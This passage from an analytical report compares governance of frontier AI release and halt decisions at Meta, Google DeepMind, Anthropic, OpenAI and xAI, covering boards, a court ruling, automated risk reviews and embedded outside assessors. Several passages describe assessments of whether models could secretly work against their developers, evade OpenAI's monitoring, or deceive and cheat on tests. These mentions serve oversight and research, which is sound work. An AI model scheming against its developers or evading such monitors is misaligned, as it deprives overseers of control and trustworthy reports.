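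Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase without a jury. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), dated 6 August, he found that Facebook and Instagram had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, most of it for treating young people.

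Chatbots take up only a few paragraphs of the 68-page judgment. Biedscheid cited testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, that adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots to create sexualised interactions. The judge was unimpressed by what he called Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as intended. He thought Meta should have expected adolescents to misuse them, since it had spent much of the trial explaining how often adolescents got around its age checks.

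He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

The judgment does not mention Zuckerberg or identify who at Meta decided how the chatbots should treat minors. The state had sued the company, so Biedscheid could hold it responsible without working out which executive had overruled whom. The messages remain quoted documents, and the claim that Zuckerberg drove the decisions remains the state's allegation, not a finding of the court.

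The order shows that a court can restrict what a company's AI product does after release, whatever its chief executive prefers, but this order's reach is limited. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, reported for the Associated Press that the safeguards would apply only in New Mexico, that Meta had no deadline for introducing them and that it planned to appeal. Most of the obligations last five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if Meta pays a bond.

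Biedscheid also refused the state's request for a child safety monitor, because the state had been vague about what the monitor would measure and by what standard. Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year, so for now the court will depend heavily on Meta to learn whether its chatbots comply with the order. The state can return to court if Meta falls short, and the judge may still appoint a monitor for a particular dispute.

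New Mexico won a much larger sum from Meta in October 2026, but that ruling came in a separate case and is not evidence about the chatbots. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, among other things.

### The plan to automate risk reviews

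Meta's safety framework of April 2026 relies on a company-wide risk review to check new launches, including models that the Chief AI Officer wants to release. A year earlier, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which people had until recently done almost entirely by hand.

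Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve product and feature updates before Meta could release them to billions of users. Under the new one, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements to meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, though people still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk. NPR reported that product teams would decide whether to ask for a human review.

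Projects that take the automated route therefore no longer need approval from the assessors or anyone else outside the team before launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

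Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, had told staff in March that the company was "empowering product teams". Some of this is defensible, because a company that changes its apps constantly cannot discuss every new button at length, and reviewers who spend less time on trivial changes have more time for dangerous ones.

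The internal documents cast some doubt on Meta's answer, because they show that the company was also considering automation for AI safety, youth risk, and violent or false content. It is not publicly known whether Meta went ahead in those areas. According to an internal announcement, decisions on products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, so the change might affect European users less.

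In *Does Meta care about user safety?*, the campaign group EPIC connected the two controversies, arguing that AI cannot accurately assess such risks or make up for Meta's flawed policies. But the chatbot standards are a poor argument for human review, since human reviewers had approved them. An automated system that checked a new chatbot against those standards would have made the same mistake faster.

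Meta would probably give a new frontier model a human review, because such a launch is clearly novel and complex. Who decides which launches belong in the other 10% matters more here than the 90% figure. If the product team still decides, the company-wide review is a weaker check on the Chief AI Officer than the framework implies, particularly for later changes to a model that his staff regard as minor. Meta has not explained whether the review in the 2026 framework is the process that NPR described.

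### From a chatbot rule to a frontier model

The companion dispute was about how a product should talk to people, which a chief executive may feel as qualified as anyone to judge. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". He might be more willing to defer to specialists who told him that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An attack also could not be reversed, unlike a bad chatbot rule, which Meta could reverse within days.

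Since these messages in early 2024, Meta has also published a framework for dangerous models, appointed a Director of Alignment and Risk, and created Superintelligence Labs. Under California's Senate Bill 53, overruling the people named in that framework carries a legal risk that rejecting parental controls did not.

Even so, the case makes it more likely that Zuckerberg would have the last word on a frontier model. If managers cited his decision when settling whether parents could switch off a chatbot, two senior executives who disagreed about a flagship model would very likely expect him to settle it. The New York Times' report that abandoning Behemoth would need his approval suggests the same. His authority over such a dispute is still "inferred", because the chatbot documents concern a different kind of decision. They also don't reliably show what he would decide, since he reportedly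 supported some of the safety staff's restrictions and rejected others.

Zuckerberg would also have to hear about the disagreement. Sinha, Davis and Clegg worked in safety and policy, and the messages show staff outside the AI group arguing with its leaders. The Director of Alignment and Risk works for Alexandr Wang, who could settle an argument about a Muse model himself before Zuckerberg heard about it.

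## The same questions put to Anthropic and OpenAI

Mark Zuckerberg would probably settle a dispute about a model at Meta, and Sundar Pichai would probably settle one at Google, but outsiders can only infer much of what happens below them. This may be because both labs are part of larger companies with other businesses, several layers of management and boards that have much else to discuss, any of which could make it hard to see who decides. If so, decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI should be easier to trace, because each is a standalone developer with its own board.

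The table covers the same questions for all four companies. "The chief executive's line" means everyone who reports to the chief executive, directly or through other managers.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a release, on paper? | The Launch Review forum (members unknown); Koray Kavukcuoglu has the final say on "major decisions" | The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | The chief executive or someone he chooses (2025 policy) |
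| Can anyone outside the chief executive's line block it? | Alphabet's board, by instructing management (inferred) | Meta's board (inferred), though Zuckerberg can replace it | The board (inferred); a separate trust selects directors | Yes, a committee of the nonprofit's board (stated in 2025) |
| Do outside assessors work inside? | None known | None known | Yes, since October 2026 | Yes, under agreements announced in November 2026 |
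| May outside assessors publish? | METR published a joint assessment in 2026 | The same | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, with redactions and possible delays |
| Is any use of halt authority on record? | None against a model | None against a frontier model | Only by the US government, in June 2026 | None against a model; the board removed the chief executive in 2023 |

### Who decides and who could refuse

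Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided together whether to release a model. They had to share the decision with the board and the company's trust before going ahead. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, also from 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he chose could accept the remaining risk after hearing from a Safety Advisory Group of employees. The group also "reviews and approves" the threat models behind OpenAI's tests, according to a passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Either company may have changed these roles since.

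Three of the four companies, including Meta, have named an office that approves releases, so Google's unnamed "governance function" looks more like a drafting choice than a result of DeepMind belonging to a larger company.

OpenAI differs most from the others in who could refuse a release. Its Safety and Security Committee was weak when it began in May 2024. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that the committee would make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and that Altman would lead it, weeks after dismantling an earlier safety team. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority to delay a release.

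After reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, Delaware's attorney general publicly described a stronger version of this power in October 2025. The committee may demand safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and Kolter was to stay off the company's own board.

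OpenAI's committee has a clearer published power to block a model than any body at Google, Meta or Anthropic. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used it, so the link is stated but not yet firm. According to OpenAI's 2024 description, the company's leaders brief the committee on test results, so, like Carla in the invented lab, it could have a valid veto but an incomplete file.

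Anthropic has no known equivalent. It has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that exists to protect the company's public mission. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic said that it selects members of the board and advises the board and management. The trust has used its power to select directors, for example by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic. It therefore has demonstrated power over who sits on the board, but its only stated power over models is to advise.

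Even so, an Anthropic director selected by the trust could oppose Amodei, the chief executive, with less fear of losing the seat than a Meta director would have in opposing Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg can vote out any director who opposes him, but the people who selected the Anthropic director don't run the company.

### Assessors with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside assessors continuing access to Anthropic, much like employees have. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which says the assessors would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

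At the end of the month, six AI companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an agreement at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mentions that federal legislation may follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) critically summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

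The case for letting assessors in is that a test of the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach arose much earlier in development than such a test. Some of the worst dangers also come from a company's procedures, which an outsider who receives only the model can't see. These procedures determine whether monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do after an alarm.

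Anthropic first gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

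Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work but says pooled or government money would be better. An assessor that depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient, a problem Anthropic at least admits.

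OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
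| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

The assessors get some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Altman had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but sees Goodfire's part as close to contract work. He thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House agreement, but not Altman's pledge. The projects are also short. Transluce's, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot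 with OpenAI*, lasts six weeks, which might not include a disputed release for the assessors to watch.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This second restriction matters especially for tracing authority. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a manager ignored a safety objection in March. A model's weights contain no trace of that, and there may be no document either, so OpenAI could keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the deal.

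Gyges objects that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has there, and because some METR staff, as METR acknowledges, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He is right about the authority. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can give it orders. In Nancy Leveson's terms, METR supplies feedback but has no control action. Despite Gyges's objection, that feedback is useful to anyone who wants to know how a company makes its decisions.

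### Whether Google and Meta have let anyone in

Google and Meta seem to have been about as open as Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR study in February and March 2026. The study examined the risk that AI agents used inside the four companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

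The difference came in the autumn. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced assessors based inside the company, although the September agreement they both signed includes independent audits. They may be negotiating, or may have decided that outside audits are enough.

This is the clearest split between embedded and standalone companies in the comparison, but it covers only four companies. If being embedded made no difference and exactly two of the four let assessors in, those two would be Anthropic and OpenAI one time in six by chance. Their arrangements are also only weeks old, and began with public promises that their chief executives, Amodei and Altman, made within days of each other. Competition between the two men explains the timing at least as well as company structure does.

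### What Anthropic kept back

METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report has already shown that the public version understated AI's effect on the company's research. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said a figure above two seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

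In a later report, METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic broadly agreed, but it had removed much of the evidence from the public report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full text. Anthropic refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), arguing that the missing information could speed up other developers. It accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

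Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would make the problem worse. But the reason is much weaker when a committee offers to keep the report secret. Either way, a standalone developer has withheld evidence from a parliament on a question directly relevant to when the developer should slow down. This kind of secrecy can therefore occur without a corporate structure like Google's or Meta's.

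### Two interventions from above

The clearest halt at any of the four companies came from outside, when the US government's export control order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a critical commentary. It ended after a government agency reviewed and approved the thresholds of the model's cybersecurity filters, and the commentary argues that Anthropic can no longer loosen them freely. If so, an official outside the company now shares authority over one of its safeguards.

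OpenAI's board used its most drastic power in November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive. He was back after about a week that included a mass employee revolt and a short spell at Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him soon left the board. Directors had alleged that he misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

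OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the dismissal last when so many employees sided with him. They weren't trying to stop a model, but the episode bears on halt authority because a board that refuses a release needs some way to deal with a chief executive who ignores it, and dismissal is the usual one. Kolter's committee might do better with a narrower demand, because staff who would revolt over the loss of their chief executive might accept a month's delay to a model. The committee can also now point to terms that a state attorney general has published.

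### Boards and securities filings

The most plausible reason to expect trouble at an embedded lab is that it has no independent board. A safety researcher at OpenAI who loses an argument with Altman knows which committee could still overrule Altman, even if it is hard to reach. A researcher at Google DeepMind would have to reach Alphabet's directors, who also supervise Search, YouTube and a cloud business. The comparison supports this explanation, but mostly because of OpenAI. Anthropic's directors have only the general authority that any board has, and the events of 2023 show that a board's formal power may have little effect in practice.

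A parent company could also give an embedded lab such a body without selling the lab. Alphabet could create a committee with power over Gemini releases at any time. DeepMind's founders asked for something similar and Google refused, so the lab lacks an independent board both because it is part of a larger company and because that company decided against one.

Alphabet's securities filings cover advertising in much more detail than critical capability levels, whereas Anthropic's business is almost entirely AI. Other companies leave the question of whether they have reached a safety threshold to their safety reports, but Anthropic also addressed it for investors. In the amended S-1 it filed in November 2026 (the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public), Anthropic said that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what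 it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

But this source is new. Anthropic first submitted its draft confidentially, as it announced at the time, so the public couldn't read it. Alphabet and Meta have published proxy statements every year since they were listed, so anyone can work out who controls the votes at either company. The top of the chain has therefore been easier to trace at Alphabet and Meta than at the standalone developers for most of the developers' history.

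Shareholders can also ask a listed parent questions it would rather not answer. Proposal 11 failed in June 2026, but Alphabet had to publish its reasons for opposing it. Court cases go further. New Mexico used one to obtain messages about Zuckerberg's part in the chatbot rules. A state can sue a standalone developer too, but a parent with billions of users and a long history gives prosecutors and investors more occasions to ask for records, some of which will mention AI.

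### Separate approvals, mixed duties and reorganisations

Embedded labs put their models into many products, each with its own review, so a delay like that of Gemini 3.5 Pro is hard to attribute. But the number of product reviews doesn't explain why the person who approves the model itself should be anonymous. Meta names its Chief AI Officer as the approver, even though its models also pass through a separate company-wide risk review.

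Standalone developers have a milder form of this problem. SpeechMap argues that before the June suspension Anthropic could have loosened its biology filter as an ordinary product decision. Such a change can affect how dangerous a model is without a new release, and the people who approve it may not be those who approved the model. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have fewer such people than Google, since they sell fewer kinds of product, but outsiders have no list of them for any of the three companies.

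Wang and Kavukcuoglu, as executives at embedded labs, do answer for both safety and sales. But Altman and Amodei also run companies that depend on selling models, and the 2025 frameworks gave each of them a decisive part in approving releases. All four have the same conflict of interest, which is a reason to doubt that they would stop a profitable model. The overlap also makes the responsible executive easier to identify, because the same person is named for both the product and its approval.

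Documents go out of date when companies reorganise, and Google's August 2026 changes left the status of its councils unclear. OpenAI's arrangements have been no more stable. Its May 2024 announcement described a safety committee that Altman led and that could only make recommendations, but this was no longer true by that autumn. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI has also closed most of its safety teams.

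In July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed its models' cyber risks, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the company had underestimated the models' real-world hacking abilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. The underestimate may have come before the team closed, so the closure did not necessarily cause it. Google's responsibility team lost its place in Google DeepMind that summer but continued to exist.

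An employee with a complaint may be better off at the standalone companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not done so when AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, compared the five companies in an undated article. Meta said in April 2026 that it was developing a reporting channel. A published policy also shows outsiders where an objection goes after a manager rejects it.

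### xAI before and after SpaceX

xAI, which makes the Grok models, was on the same side of AIWI's comparison as the two embedded labs, although it had been founded as a separate company. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite business, absorbed it in February 2026. If joining a larger company makes a lab harder to trace, its chain of authority should have been clearer before that date than after it.

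The chain was already unclear two months before the merger. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found no conditions in xAI's framework for halting a model's development. METR also did not list xAI among the companies that intended to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, or among those that said when and how often they would run the tests. In a passage METR quotes, xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk, so an employee could hardly accuse the company of breaking them. METR listed Google DeepMind and Meta, both embedded, in every category that xAI missed.

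The earlier period is an imperfect example of independence because xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025. Musk also ran both xAI and SpaceX before they merged. Demis Hassabis gained a boss who could refuse him when Google bought DeepMind, but the SpaceX merger put no one new above Musk, so it may have changed little about who could stop a Grok model.

It is unknown whether SpaceX has kept, revised or abandoned xAI's framework, or whether anyone other than Musk could now halt a model there. We therefore can't conclude from the merger that becoming part of a larger company made it harder to trace who can stop xAI's models. A safety report from before the merger and one from after would allow a comparison, if both named whoever approved the release. So would a documented case in which SpaceX's managers overruled the AI staff, or the staff refused them.
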